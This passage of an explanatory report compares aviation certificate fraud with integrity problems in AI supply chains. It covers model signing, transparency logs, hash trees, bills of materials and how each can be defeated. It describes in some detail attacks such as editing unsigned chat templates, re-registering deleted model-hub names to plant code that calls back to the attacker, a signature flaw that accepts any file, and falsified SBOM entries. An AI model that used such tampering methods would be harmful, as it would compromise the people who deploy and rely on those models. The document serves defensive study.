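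| | Handwritten changes | Computer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1996–2006 | 2002–2015 |
| Leader | A plant manager | Dennis Balius |
| Known false results | About 2,019 | At least 4,126 |
| Customers affected | More than 200 | About 251 |
| Sales | $2.1 million | $6.8 million |
| Company's profit | $420,000 | $1.4 million |
| Leader's bonuses over the period | $170,130 | $51,412 |

The profit was roughly $300 per known false result. The bonuses depended partly on production, so the people who decided whether metal passed had a personal reason not to scrap it.

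Colleagues objected more than once. An employee who found the altered paper forms took them to Balius, who was by then changing results himself, and later to a quality manager. The manager replied that new software would soon make handwritten changes impossible. In July 2014 a laboratory technician wrote to the head of the main plant that faking tests was "a daily practice". The plant head passed the complaint to the same quality manager, and the changes continued.

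NASA's inspector general had subpoenaed the company in April 2013. Sapa at first supplied black-and-white scans of the paper forms, which hid the differences in ink colour. Investigators asked for the originals in 2014, and the company's own lawyers noticed the second colour while preparing them. When the lawyers interviewed Balius, he did not mention the computer scheme, which continued until the company discovered it in the summer of 2015. Unlike a change made in different ink, a changed number in a database leaves no visible mark, so finding it depends on whether the software has kept the old value.

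The companies agreed to pay $46 million, and Balius received a three-year prison sentence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results*.

### Whether the aluminium destroyed two satellites

NASA blames Sapa's metal for the loss of two climate satellites, the Orbiting Carbon Observatory in 2009 and Glory in 2011. Both flew on Taurus XL rockets, and both were lost when the fairing, the shell that protects a satellite during the climb, failed to separate. A small explosive charge should have split the fairing at its frangible joints, which contained Sapa extrusions. NASA puts the loss at more than $700 million.

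The companies admitted falsifying the certificates, but the link to the launch failures is less certain. NASA's board of inquiry into the Glory failure had no physical evidence from the rocket and relied on telemetry, simulations, interviews and tests on other hardware. The early inquiries into both losses found no technical root cause, and NASA blamed the aluminium only after several more years of investigation.

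Physical tests do support NASA's case. NASA tested extrusions from a March 2007 order and found that they failed, although Sapa's certificate showed passes. However, the U.S. Department of Justice says nobody could recover the original computer data for that order, so it is unknown whether Balius's team altered the results. Sapa disputes NASA's conclusions, and the civil settlement did not determine liability. NASA's explanation is plausible and the most detailed available, but NASA was an injured party and no court has tested its finding.

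NASA tests some components itself. Jim Norman, its director for launch services, said it cannot retest every one, so it requires and pays suppliers to test and certify certain components. Calling Sapa would not have helped a suspicious customer, because Sapa's records contained the same false numbers as its certificates.

### Repair tags in Florida

Used parts offer a different opportunity for fraud. A part sold "as removed" has come off an aircraft without any claim that it still works. The buyer must re-establish its airworthiness before installing it, according to AviationPros' *Executives at a Miami company sold used airplane parts as airworthy*. An approved repair station can do this by inspecting, testing or overhauling the part and attaching a tag, the trade's name for a release certificate. The tag makes the part more valuable, but this work costs money.

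From 2012 into 2019, Daniel Navarro, vice president of the Florida parts distributor Sofly Aviation Services, and his colleague Jorge Guerrero bought parts in as-removed condition and resold them with tags falsely stating that they had been overhauled, inspected or repaired. The tags usually carried the FAA certificate number of a real repair station that had never done the work, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Florida Residents Plead Guilty to Conspiring to Sell and Export Aircraft*. Buyers included Canadian airlines and a US defence contractor. A buyer who looked up the number would have found a genuine, approved business, so they needed to ask the repair station about the particular part.

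Both men pleaded guilty on 6 March 2024 to conspiring to defraud the United States. The Aviation Week opinion article *Unapproved Aircraft Parts May Be More Of A Problem Than You Realize* dates the pleas to 2023, perhaps because the case number is from that year. In May 2024 a judge sentenced Navarro to 30 months in prison and Guerrero to a year and a day, and ordered them to repay at least $204,055, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Vice President and employee of Florida aircraft parts broker sentenced*.

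Another Florida case is closer to Sapa's. Edward Carl Fernandez was an FAA designee authorized to issue Form 8130-3. Brokers emailed him photographs of parts along with forms they had already filled in, and he signed without inspecting the parts, according to *Former Airworthiness Rep Pleads Guilty to Parts Fraud* (2018), a report by the aviation news service AIN. Because his signature and authority were both real, a buyer could not have detected the fraud by asking him whether he had signed.

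The mechanic David Alexander Barcena used tags from a former employer to certify valves, a hydraulic reservoir assembly and a landing-gear actuator. He pleaded guilty in August 2021, as AIN (2021) reported.

Such prosecutions are fairly regular. Between 2012 and 2017 the FAA closed 118 reports and investigations of suspected unapproved parts, which led to 51 convictions, according to Aviation Week. The figures do not include false tags that went unnoticed.

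### Five forms of forgery

The aviation cases and the Sapa case involve five forms of forgery, all of which can also affect the documents for an AI model or dataset. "Forgery" is a loose term here, because in three of the forms the document itself is authentic.

*An altered genuine certificate* is one that its issuer completed and somebody else then changed. Zamora altered certificates from TAP, and Sapa's staff altered an outside laboratory's test forms. If the issuer kept a copy, comparing the two will reveal the change. In AI, someone could copy a developer's model card and raise one of the test scores.

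An *invented issuer* is a person or organisation named on a document that it did not issue. The issuer may not exist, like the Safran employee whose signature was on AOG's damper certificate, or it may be real but unaware of the document, like the repair station whose number Navarro and Guerrero used. An AI model's download page could similarly display a safety report attributed to a testing laboratory that does not exist.

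*A genuine certificate attached to another item* accurately describes a different item from the one the buyer receives. Staff at Sapa's plant did something close to this when they reassigned one customer's test result to another customer's order, although they had to alter the name on the form. The issuer will confirm that such a certificate is authentic, so the buyer has to compare its details with the item. An AI equivalent would be a fine-tuned model published with the original model's unedited card, whose test results apply only to the original.

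*A false statement by an authorised issuer* is a lie by someone who has the right to make the statement. Fernandez's uninspected parts and Sapa's certificates are examples. The issuer's records may match the lie, so exposing it usually takes a test of the item, an inside witness or an investigator with legal powers. An AI developer could sign a statement that a model's training data contained no test questions, knowing that it did.

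An honestly issued certificate can still be wrong if it relies on a false document from further up the supply chain. This happened to any company that relied on the forged Baoji certificates and certified parts made from the titanium in good faith. It can truthfully confirm that it issued its own certificate, and its records will support it. Finding the forgery meant checking with Baoji, the supposed source. Similarly, an AI company could list a dataset as free for commercial use in its bill of materials because the dataset's publisher had lied about the licence.

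One shipment can involve several of these forms. For the 2002 order, Sapa's staff altered a genuine laboratory form, used its result for a second customer as well, and then issued false certificates in Sapa's own name. If the contractors relied on those certificates in their own paperwork for the government, they issued honest certificates based on false ones.

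## Signing a model or dataset: how it is done and what the signature proves

Zamora could edit TAP's certificates because nothing in the PDFs tied their text to the person who had signed them. A digital signature ties a document's text to its signer. For an AI model, it can also tie the document to the model's files, because the signed statement contains their hashes. The signature therefore helps an inspector check whether this is the item described and who made it, which are two of the inspector's four questions.

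The main format designed for AI models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, a software industry group. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the software in April 2025, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the format two months later. According to the launch announcement, the reason for the project was that nothing on model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face indicated whether an uploaded model matched what its trainers had intended.

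### From a folder of files to one signature

A downloaded model is usually a folder with some weight files, some settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can process. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, advises against signing each file separately. Users would have to collect and check many signatures, and the files could drift out of step with one another. OMS puts one signature on the whole folder. The signer's software works through these steps:

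1. It computes a hash of every file, for example with SHA-256. It can hash a very large file in portions.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest with a fixed layout, because even a stray space would change the signed bytes.
3. It writes the manifest as an in-toto statement. In-toto is a general format for claims about software, and each statement contains the hashes of its subjects, the type of claim and the claim itself.
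4. It signs the statement with a private key and puts the statement and signature in one envelope.
5. It adds the certificate or public key that a verifier will need, and saves the result as a separate file. The model's own files stay unchanged.

The recipient's software checks who signed and whether the signature matches the manifest. It then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest, and any mismatch fails the check. Someone who uses only some of the files can check those alone, which helps when a hub offers the same model in several formats. CoSAI also suggests that hubs reject uploads containing files that the manifest doesn't list.

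Suppose a toy model has two weight files, one containing only the word "hello" and the other only "world". After the publisher signs the model, someone changes one byte in the second file.

| File | Signed contents | Hash in manifest | Downloaded contents | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weights-1 | hello | 2cf24dba… | hello | 2cf24dba… |
| weights-2 | world | 486ea462… | World | 78ae647d… |

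The second row doesn't match, so the check fails. The forger could write 78ae647d… into the manifest to make all the hashes match, but the publisher's signature would then no longer match the manifest. To get a valid signature, the forger would have to sign the new manifest with a different key. The hashes and signature would then all be valid, but the signer would not be the publisher.

A signature also covers only what the signer chose to list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes the common practice of signing a model's weights but not its templates, the text that software wraps around a user's message before passing it to the model. An attacker can then change the model's behavior by editing a template, and every signed hash will still match. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs prevents this attack, but according to the paper,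 such signing is rare on open hubs, where people treat templates as ordinary editable code. The original signature doesn't cover a quantized copy either, because the copy's bytes differ, and *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) takes its title from this gap.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, since an insider could alter it in between. Recipients should check the signature straight after downloading the model and ideally again just before loading it.

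### Whose key it is

OMS works with three kinds of key, which differ in what the recipient must know beforehand and in how much a thief gains by stealing the secret.

| Kind of key | What the recipient needs | How long a stolen secret works |
|---|---|---|
| Plain key pair | The publisher's public key | Until recipients stop trusting that key |
| Certificate chain | The root certificate of an authority | Until the certificate expires or the authority revokes it |
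| Sigstore | The signer's account name and login provider | Normally minutes |

A plain public key doesn't identify its owner, so the recipient has to get it through a channel that a forger doesn't control. The model's download page is not such a channel, because a forger who can replace the model there can also replace the key, just as they could replace a hash.

With a certificate chain, an authority vouches that a key belongs to a particular organisation. This suits a company that runs its own authority for its staff. However, the sample command that Maruseac and colleagues give for checking such a signature includes a root certificate but no signer's name. It would presumably accept a signature from anyone with a certificate under that root, which for a public authority could be a great many people.

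Sigstore, an open-source signing system, avoids long-lived keys. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, a developer or an automated training job logs in through an identity provider and receives a certificate that links a new key to that login. The certificate lasts about ten minutes. The signer uses the key to sign the model, then deletes the key. To verify the model, the recipient enters the signer's account name and identity provider, and doesn't need a key from the publisher.

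Sigstore also records each signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public record that people can add to but not alter. A company can search the log for its own name and find signatures that it didn't make. Safran had no such record to check for AOG's forgeries. The log only helps if somebody checks it, though, and they can find a forged signature only after it has been made.

The log can also show when a file was signed. Most people check a signature long after its ten-minute certificate has expired, so they need evidence that the signing took place in time. Either a log entry or a separate timestamp can supply it. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a way around this protection that the security company found in November 2026. Ed25519, a common signature method, uses points on a curve as public keys, and Sigstore accepted a point that acts like zero. Checking an Ed25519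 signature involves multiplying the public key by a number derived from the message. With this key the result is always zero, whatever the message, so a single 64-byte signature fitted every possible file. Because the signature never changed, a timestamp obtained during the ten minutes would also work for anything the attacker signed later.

One stolen login token could have given an attacker the permanent ability to sign under the victim's name. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers issued fixes the same day. The fixes cover several verification programs, so recipients need to update their own copies.

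### Datasets and hash trees

Developers can sign a dataset of a few files the same way they sign a model, and the OMS format allows datasets in its file list. For larger collections, C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* adapts a system best known for signing photographs and videos. A top-level record lists the hash of each file or of each partition, such as the training and test portions. The record for a fine-tuned model lists the base model and the added training data, while the record for a checkpoint lists the previous checkpoint and the dataset. If developers kept such records, a user could trace a model back through its versions, although the accuracy of each record would still depend on its signer's honesty.

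A signature on a list of web addresses doesn't cover the images or text stored at those addresses, which someone can change by buying an expired domain. The publisher therefore needs to hash each item when collecting it and sign those hashes too. An image that a website has merely recompressed will also fail the hash check, so the user loses some harmless items.

If a publisher hashes a collection as one long file, adding or correcting one item means hashing everything again. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids this. The software hashes each item separately, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. The publisher signs the root. In a collection of about a million items, changing one item means recalculating only its hash and 20 others, one for each level of the tree above it.

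Training presents a different difficulty, because software usually shuffles the data and may mix items from several suppliers. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, a system for checking models and datasets on graphics processors (GPUs), use a method called lattice hashing. It turns each item into a row of 16-bit numbers and adds the rows together, discarding anything that overflows. For two collections A and B with no items in common,

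H(A and B together) = H(A) + H(B).

Sentry keeps a running total for each supplier during training, and at the end compares each total with the one the supplier signed. Shuffling doesn't matter, because addition gives the same total in any order. The method can also remove an item by subtraction.

A sum of hashes gives a forger more options than an ordinary hash does. Someone who can invent many items may be able to find a set whose hashes add up to the right total. The standard remedy is to make the total very long, and Sentry's, at 64 bytes, looks short for this. The design needs closer security analysis before anyone relies on it against a determined attacker.

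### What hashing costs

Hashing requires reading every byte, so the time it takes grows with the size of the model. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, an 8.6-gigabyte model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that speed, a 100-gigabyte model would take about five minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) also gives a time of several minutes for 100 gigabytes.

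This delay is small for someone who checks a model once on arrival, since downloading 100 gigabytes over a one-gigabit connection already takes more than 13 minutes. The time adds up for a company that handles dozens of model variants a day or wants to check each one whenever it loads. Gan and Ghodsi favour frequent checks because insiders can alter files that have already passed inspection. They cite an intern who sabotaged AI models at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

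Sentry speeds up hashing by cutting the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and processing many at once on a GPU. With hash trees, it was up to 269 times faster than a CPU when using SHA3, a less common hash method. With SHA-256, which modern CPUs have special instructions for, the best speedup on the same GPU was about 30 times. Lattice hashing was up to 500 times faster than a CPU version that Gan and Ghodsi wrote themselves. The SHA-256 comparison probably also overstates Sentry's advantage, because the CPU hashed each model in one sequence, whereas OMS can hash several files in parallel.

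The fastest version used 54 megabytes of extra memory for GPT2-XL. A simpler version that first copied the weights into one continuous block used another 8.6 gigabytes. Signing the finished record took between 9 and 38 milliseconds, so hashing takes almost all the time.

Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, aim to hash a gigabyte in under a millisecond. That seems optimistic, because their own figures have a GPU reading its memory at about a terabyte a second, and at that speed just reading a gigabyte would take a millisecond. They also want the hardware to prove that nobody tampered with the check, but that depends on Intel features that were not yet available when they wrote.

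Gan and Ghodsi measured the share of dataset loading time spent on authentication. For the image collection CIFAR-10, it fell from 41 per cent on an ordinary processor to 13 per cent with Sentry. For HellaSwag, a set of text questions, it fell from 76 to 5 per cent. Both collections are small. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images come to about 150 megabytes, so the results are weak evidence of how Sentry would perform on a dataset gathered from much of the web.

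### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA is the clearest adopter. According to CoSAI, every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has an OMS signature. Engineers from Google, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and Red Hat also helped with the project, but that doesn't show that these companies sign their own models. There seems to be no public count of signed models on Hugging Face.

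Checking lags behind signing, even for NVIDIA's models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that the systems that download and run models still leave verification to the user. A tool that Red Hat distributes can automate the check on Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines. It adds a verification step before a model starts, but only for jobs that an administrator has labelled.

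### A valid signature from the wrong signer

A forger who cannot sign as NVIDIA can still alter an NVIDIA model and sign it from a newly created account. Software that checks only whether the signature is valid will accept the altered model. The Florida firm that bought AOG's turbine blade had a similar problem. The blade's certificate was signed, but the firm had no list of Safran's signatories to check the signature against.

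The remedy is to decide in advance whose signature to accept. CoSAI recommends a written policy on which identities an organisation trusts. CoSAI's procedure first checks the signer against that policy. The policy can also contain other rules, such as a ban on pickle, a file format that can run code when opened.

Recipients also need a reliable source for the signer's name. If they copy it from an impostor's model page, the impostor's signature will pass the check, just as AOG's invented quality staff could vouch for AOG's certificates. It is safer to take the name from the publisher's own website, a contract or an earlier release that the recipient has reason to trust.

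### An old name with a new owner

A model's address on Hugging Face consists of its author's account name and the model's name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when an author deleted an account, anyone could register its name. The new owner could then upload a different model at the old address.

The researchers tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services that both offered Hugging Face models whose authors had deleted their accounts. The team registered some of the deleted account names and uploaded models containing code that opened a connection back to its own computers. When it deployed the models through the cloud services, it gained access to the environments running them. It also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models with reusable names.

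The danger is harder to notice after a model has moved to a new owner. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, so users' software keeps working and they have no reason to change the address it uses. If the former owner then deletes the old account and an attacker registers the same name, the redirect stops and the software downloads the attacker's model.

Google began daily scans for abandoned models after Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025. Unit 42 advises users to keep their own copies of important models, search their code for reusable names, and request a specific version instead of the latest. Hugging Face identifies a version by a code computed from its contents, so an attacker who recreates the address cannot easily recreate the version.

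A signature helps here only if the trusted identity is more durable than the account name. Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that Bloom Security demonstrated this weakness in npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. Npm lets a maintainer authorise a GitHub repository to publish a package, but it recorded only the repository's name and ignored the permanent number that GitHub also assigns. If the maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, an attacker could claim the old name and publish new versions of the package. Each version would have a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository, which now had the trusted name.

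More than 1,500 packages were open to this attack. GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October 2026. A new authorisation now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub didn't say whether the fix also covers authorisations already in use. Nobody knows whether attackers exploited the flaw before GitHub announced the fix.

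### Stolen accounts and hijacked builds

Many software projects use an automated build service to turn source code into packages. The service can issue a provenance attestation, a signed record of which source code and build process produced each package. On 11 May 2026, attackers used the build process of TanStack, a group of popular JavaScript tools, to publish 84 malicious package files with valid attestations. The attack later spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

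SLSA (2026), the project behind a set of security levels for software builds, describes the attack. The attacker proposed a code change, and a badly configured process ran it with TanStack's privileges. The code left malicious files in a shared store, which TanStack's release process later used. During the release, those files read a login token from the computer's memory and used it to publish the packages. The attestations were accurate. They named the correct repository and build process, and an inspector would have found that they matched TanStack's build records.

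SLSA argues that a build service meeting its Level 3 would have stopped the attack, because that level requires the service to keep builds from affecting one another or reaching the signing credentials. Some news reports said the packages met Level 3, but npm's built-in attestations reach only Level 2. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but its argument is sound for these two weaknesses, since the attack relied on both. SLSA concedes that its levels do not cover the faulty configuration that let the attacker in, and that no rule about attestations can help once hostile code is running inside a trusted build.

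Other defences use evidence besides the attestation. Both runs that published TanStack's malicious packages ended in failure, so an alert for releases from failed runs could have caught them within minutes. Independent parties can also rebuild a package from its source and compare the result. That works less well for AI models, because training is expensive and involves randomness, so a second run on the same data may produce different weights.

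Three weeks later, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's compromised GitHub account to add code without review. According to Unit 42, the project's own build process then produced at least 32 malicious packages with valid attestations. The build service itself worked correctly. A rule that accepts only packages whose source code has a signed record of review might have helped. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another malicious npm package with valid provenance.

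All these cases involve ordinary software, but a model publisher that signs through an automated build process has the same weaknesses.

### A true signature on a false statement

Sapa issued its certificates itself, so a digital signature would only have protected their false test results from alteration. Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence* that a valid signature shows neither that the signed claims are true nor that the signer included every relevant fact.

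CoSAI accepts this. It treats every signed statement as a claim by a named party, and recommends that recipients reduce their trust in anyone who turns out to have lied. The signature makes this easier because the liar cannot plausibly blame a forger, unless somebody stole the key. This approach is reasonable for an established company with a reputation to lose, but it does little about an account created last week. It also works only after somebody discovers the lie, which took at least 19 years in Sapa's case.

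### No signature at all

The easiest way to get around a signature may be to delete it. The altered model will then load without a warning unless the recipient's software requires a signature.

Ordinary software has had signatures for much longer than AI models have, but its users often don't check them either. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, Ryan (2026) tested 25 package managers, the programs developers use to download software components, by simulating a compromised server that inserted malicious code into popular packages. Only the manager for the Go programming language verified signatures by default. Six others could do so after extra configuration, nine had missing or incomplete checks, and nine had no signatures to verify.

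Organisations could refuse anything unsigned from publishers that are known to sign everything. For example, an NVIDIA model from the NGC catalogue should fail inspection if it arrives without a signature. Few organisations could apply this rule to every open model today, because they would lose access to too many of them.

A rule requiring attestations would have stopped only part of the December 2024 attack on the computer-vision company Ultralytics. According to *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026), the first malicious releases came through the company's own release process and had valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen token, and the rule would have blocked those releases because they had no attestations.

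## Bills of materials for AI systems: making one and checking one

In August 2023, regulators asked airlines to search for parts from AOG Technics, but an airline that had bought them through another dealer might have had no record of AOG's name. Companies that run software face a similar search whenever somebody finds a flaw in a library, which is ready-made code that other programs include. One program may contain hundreds of libraries, some inside others, and its users rarely know which ones. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's libraries in a form that a computer can search.

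Özkan, Zou and Singelée (2024), in *Supply Chain Insecurity*, give the example of Poco, a C++ library with a security flaw in versions before 1.13. A company that holds a software bill of materials (SBOM) for every program it runs can use them to find and replace old versions of Poco. This works only if the SBOMs are complete. According to *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and 17 partner agencies, recipients should be able to conclude that a new flaw does not affect them if the SBOM doesn't list the flawed component. Leaving a component out can therefore do as much harm as giving the wrong version.

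### How the formats describe a model

The two widely used SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover AI models and datasets as well as code. CycloneDX lists a model as another component and can record how the developer trained it in a field called "formulation". The worked example in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*, for a text-to-speech model, names the base model under "ancestors", points to a separate entry for the training data, and includes a model card with an error rate and known limitations. But it has no hashes, so nothing in it ties the entry to a particular file, and it identifies the training data only by a name and a web address.

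SPDX has separate profiles, or sets of fields, for AI and for datasets. The AI fields include the type of model, its limitations and the energy it consumes. Both profiles have the same two conformance rules, which require a bill to give the licence that the publisher declares and the licence that the bill's author concludes is correct. A bill can satisfy these rules without naming a base model or any training data, so a recipient can learn little from conformance alone about where a model came from.

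### A sample entry for a fine-tune

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model on public medical questions and its own clinic notes. The fine-tuned model's entry in a bill of materials might look like this (the names and values are invented).

| Field | Entry | What the entry rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | clinic-helper-7b, 1.2 | Publisher's word |
| Hash of weights | SHA-256: 9f31c0a2… | The files: recompute the hash |
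| Architecture | Transformer, 7 billion weights | The files: inspect the weights and settings |
| Base model | open-base-7b, version 2.0, SHA-256: 41d87be6… | Publisher's word |
| Dataset 1 | Public medical questions, SHA-256: c27a05f1… | Publisher's word |
| Dataset 2 | 40,000 private clinic notes, SHA-256: 5be0937d… | Publisher's word |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Publisher's word, though the recipient can look up the base model's licence |
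| Training settings | 3 passes over the data, learning rate 0.00002 | Publisher's word |

The hashes of the base model and the datasets are still useful because they identify exactly which files the publisher means. A recipient can download the public dataset and confirm that it is the same one, but a match doesn't show that the publisher trained on it. The weights hash is stronger evidence because the recipient has the weights and can check the hash against them.

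Ordinary software is easier to check than an AI model, because a library is usually present in the finished program, where an inspector can look for it. Training leaves no separate copy of the dataset in the weights, and fine-tuning changes the base model's weights. Spirit's engineers had a similar difficulty with the titanium, since they could test the alloy but could not see how it had been forged and heated.

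A publisher can list a private dataset without revealing it. For regulated and sensitive data, *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends tying the data to the bill instead of exposing it. If the clinic company faces a dispute, an auditor with access to the notes can hash them and confirm that they are the notes the company listed.

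### Where the entries come from

The simplest way to make a bill of materials is to type it in. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) criticises one such proposal from the company Manifest Cyber for having no hashes or signatures and for depending on the developer's honesty and accuracy.

Software can also write the bill, but the bill's accuracy and completeness depend on the source. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, has a generator that reads a model's page on Hugging Face, including its model card, licence and settings, and puts the information into CycloneDX format. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) used this generator to measure how complete such bills are. The researchers checked that each bill was readable and had the expected structure, then scored it. Neither step could detect false information,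 because a field containing a false dataset name still counts as filled.

Records made during training are a better source than descriptions written afterwards because they are harder to invent. *AIGen* (Pepe and D'Amici, 2026) presents a tool that uses fixed search rules and language models to build SPDX bills from MLflow, a program developers use to log training runs. However, the developer usually controls the log, and a language model can add mistakes.

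JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* describes a commercial product that fills in a bill of materials automatically where it can, for instance from training logs, and lets authorised users edit some fields. A recipient of such a bill needs to know which entries a person could have changed.

### AIBoMGen: the training platform writes the bill

Vandendriessche and colleagues, at Ghent University, built AIBoMGen to take the job away from the developer altogether. It works as follows:

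1. The developer uploads a model, a dataset and training settings, but cannot upload a training script or log in to the machine.
2. The platform trains the model with its own approved program in an isolated environment.
3. It hashes the inputs and the results, and records the settings and the software it used.
4. It puts the hashes in a signed in-toto record, then writes and signs a CycloneDX bill that refers to that record.

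A recipient can submit the bill to the platform, which checks its structure, its signature and the associated in-toto record. The recipient can also check the in-toto record alone, submit a file to be checked against its recorded hash, or have the platform recheck every file in its storage.

The researchers timed the process on one machine with a consumer graphics card. Writing a bill took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. That added about 3 per cent to the shortest job and under 0.2 per cent to the longest. They call the added time negligible, which is fair for these jobs. But they lengthened the jobs by repeating the training data more times, so the files stayed the same size. Hashing a larger model takes longer, though still little time compared with training it.

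They also report that AIBoMGen reliably detects unauthorised changes to the recorded files. However, in most of their security evaluation, they discuss possible attacks and defences without measuring how often each attack succeeds.

At Sapa, the people who wanted to ship the metal also controlled its test results. AIBoMGen separates those roles if the platform's operator has no stake in the model. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. Recipients would still have to trust the operator, the single key that signs every bill, the login system and the barriers that keep a malicious upload from taking over the machine. The platform also accepts poisoned data, which somebody has altered to corrupt the model, as long as the format is valid, and the bill will then record the poisoned dataset correctly.

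These guarantees leave developers with much less freedom. The prototype handles only classification (sorting items into categories) and regression (predicting numbers) from tables and images, using Google's TensorFlow software. It could not issue a bill of materials for the clinic model above. Its designers suggest that protected hardware might later let developers run their own code without losing the guarantees.

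### TAIBOM: a chain of signed statements

TAIBOM, from the University of Oxford and the company NquiringMinds, divides an AI system into parts and uses a signed statement about each (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025). It doesn't require one platform to monitor the training. A statement about a dataset contains its hash, source, licence and time of access, and several of these statements form a "data pack". The statement about the trained system refers to the data pack and the training code, and the statement about the weights refers to that system. A recipient can follow these links from the finished product back to the original datasets, whose statements may have different signers.

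Safronov and colleagues compared TAIBOM with model cards, SPDX and CycloneDX on four tasks: declaring training data, detecting poisoned data, detecting tampering, and finding the systems that a software flaw affects. They compared only features, and did not attack TAIBOM or measure how many forgeries it caught.

The TAIBOM paper probably exaggerates the difference from CycloneDX when it says that CycloneDX cannot express that certain training code produced certain weights. CycloneDX's formulation field covers model training, so an issuer can record that connection. The difference is that TAIBOM builds signed links into its design, whereas a CycloneDX issuer may leave them out.

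Comparing hashes can show that somebody changed a dataset after its supplier signed it, but not whether the data was already poisoned when the supplier signed it.

Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that "trusted" doesn't mean secure. TAIBOM relies on the honesty of dataset suppliers and signers, and on the safety of the signing system. It also has no procedure yet for withdrawing statements when a dataset turns out to be bad. For enormous datasets, Safronov's team suggests saving time by signing hashes of only a sample, which leaves the rest unprotected. If the sample covers 1 per cent of the blocks, an attacker who changes one block at random will escape detection 99 times in 100.

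### Declared, inferred or unresolved

A bill can show how much evidence supports each entry. Google's k8s-aibom, which makes bills for AI systems running on Kubernetes, sorts what it finds into three categories. In Google Cloud's example, an engineer has named the model Llama-2-7b in a program's start-up instructions, and the tool marks it "declared". According to IT Brief New Zealand, "inferred" means that the tool recognised the software from known patterns, and "unresolved" means that it detected AI activity but could not identify the details. The tool also records where it found the evidence (Koch, 2026, *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*).

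"Declared" shows only what somebody wrote in the instructions, so it is weaker than it may sound. If an attacker has put different weights in the folder called Llama-2-7b, the declaration will be clear but wrong. Koch's own scheme for recording which AI tools influenced a piece of engineering work adds a fourth label, "verified". The weights hash in the sample entry could take that label once the recipient has recomputed it, while the base model and training settings would stay "declared".

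CISA also recommends that a bill distinguish information its author doesn't know from information the author is withholding. A blank space for training data could mean either. An author who must write "unknown" or "withheld" can't leave out a known dataset without admitting it or lying. A buyer can reasonably treat a bill that withholds essential facts as incomplete.

### How a forged bill gets through

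Anyone who handles an unsigned bill can edit it, and the programs that read bills may not detect the change. Özkan and colleagues examined four programs that compare SBOMs with lists of known flaws: Dependency-Track, Grype, cve-bin-tool and bomber. None required a signature, and none compared the hashes in a bill with the actual components. Changing the version numbers in a bill was enough to produce a false report. An attacker could do the same to a signed bill by deleting the signature. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of earlier research, calls tampering a fundamental barrier to relying on SBOMs and cites evidence that few issuers sign them.

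A signature does not protect against false information added before signing. In a second experiment, Özkan and colleagues acted as a dishonest developer and edited the text file from which the generator reads version numbers. The program still contained Poco 1.9, but the generator listed the safe version, 1.13. An honest colleague would then have signed the false bill. The trick worked for six of the eight programming languages they tried. It failed for Java and Rust because their tools download whichever version the file specifies, so the edit would have replaced the flawed version with a safe one.

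In JavaScript, the tampering left a trace because the generator produced no hashes for any component after the researchers changed one version number. An inspector who knew that the generator normally includes hashes could have become suspicious, as with the missing printed text on AOG's forged FAA forms.

Their remedy is to hash the component itself and compare the result with the official hash for the version named in the bill. Their working version for Python checks each downloaded package against the public package index. It has to keep the original downloads, because Python's installer normally discards them after unpacking and the installed files no longer match the official hash. The same check works for AI when a product includes an unmodified open model, but not for the base model of a fine-tune, because the product no longer contains the original file.

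*An omitted dataset* is harder to find. Suppose the clinic company also trained its model on a pirated textbook and left it off the list. The list's signature would still be valid, and every hash on it would match. For ordinary software, CISA suggests using tools that analyse the finished program to find unlisted components, but model weights contain no inventory of training data for such tools to extract.

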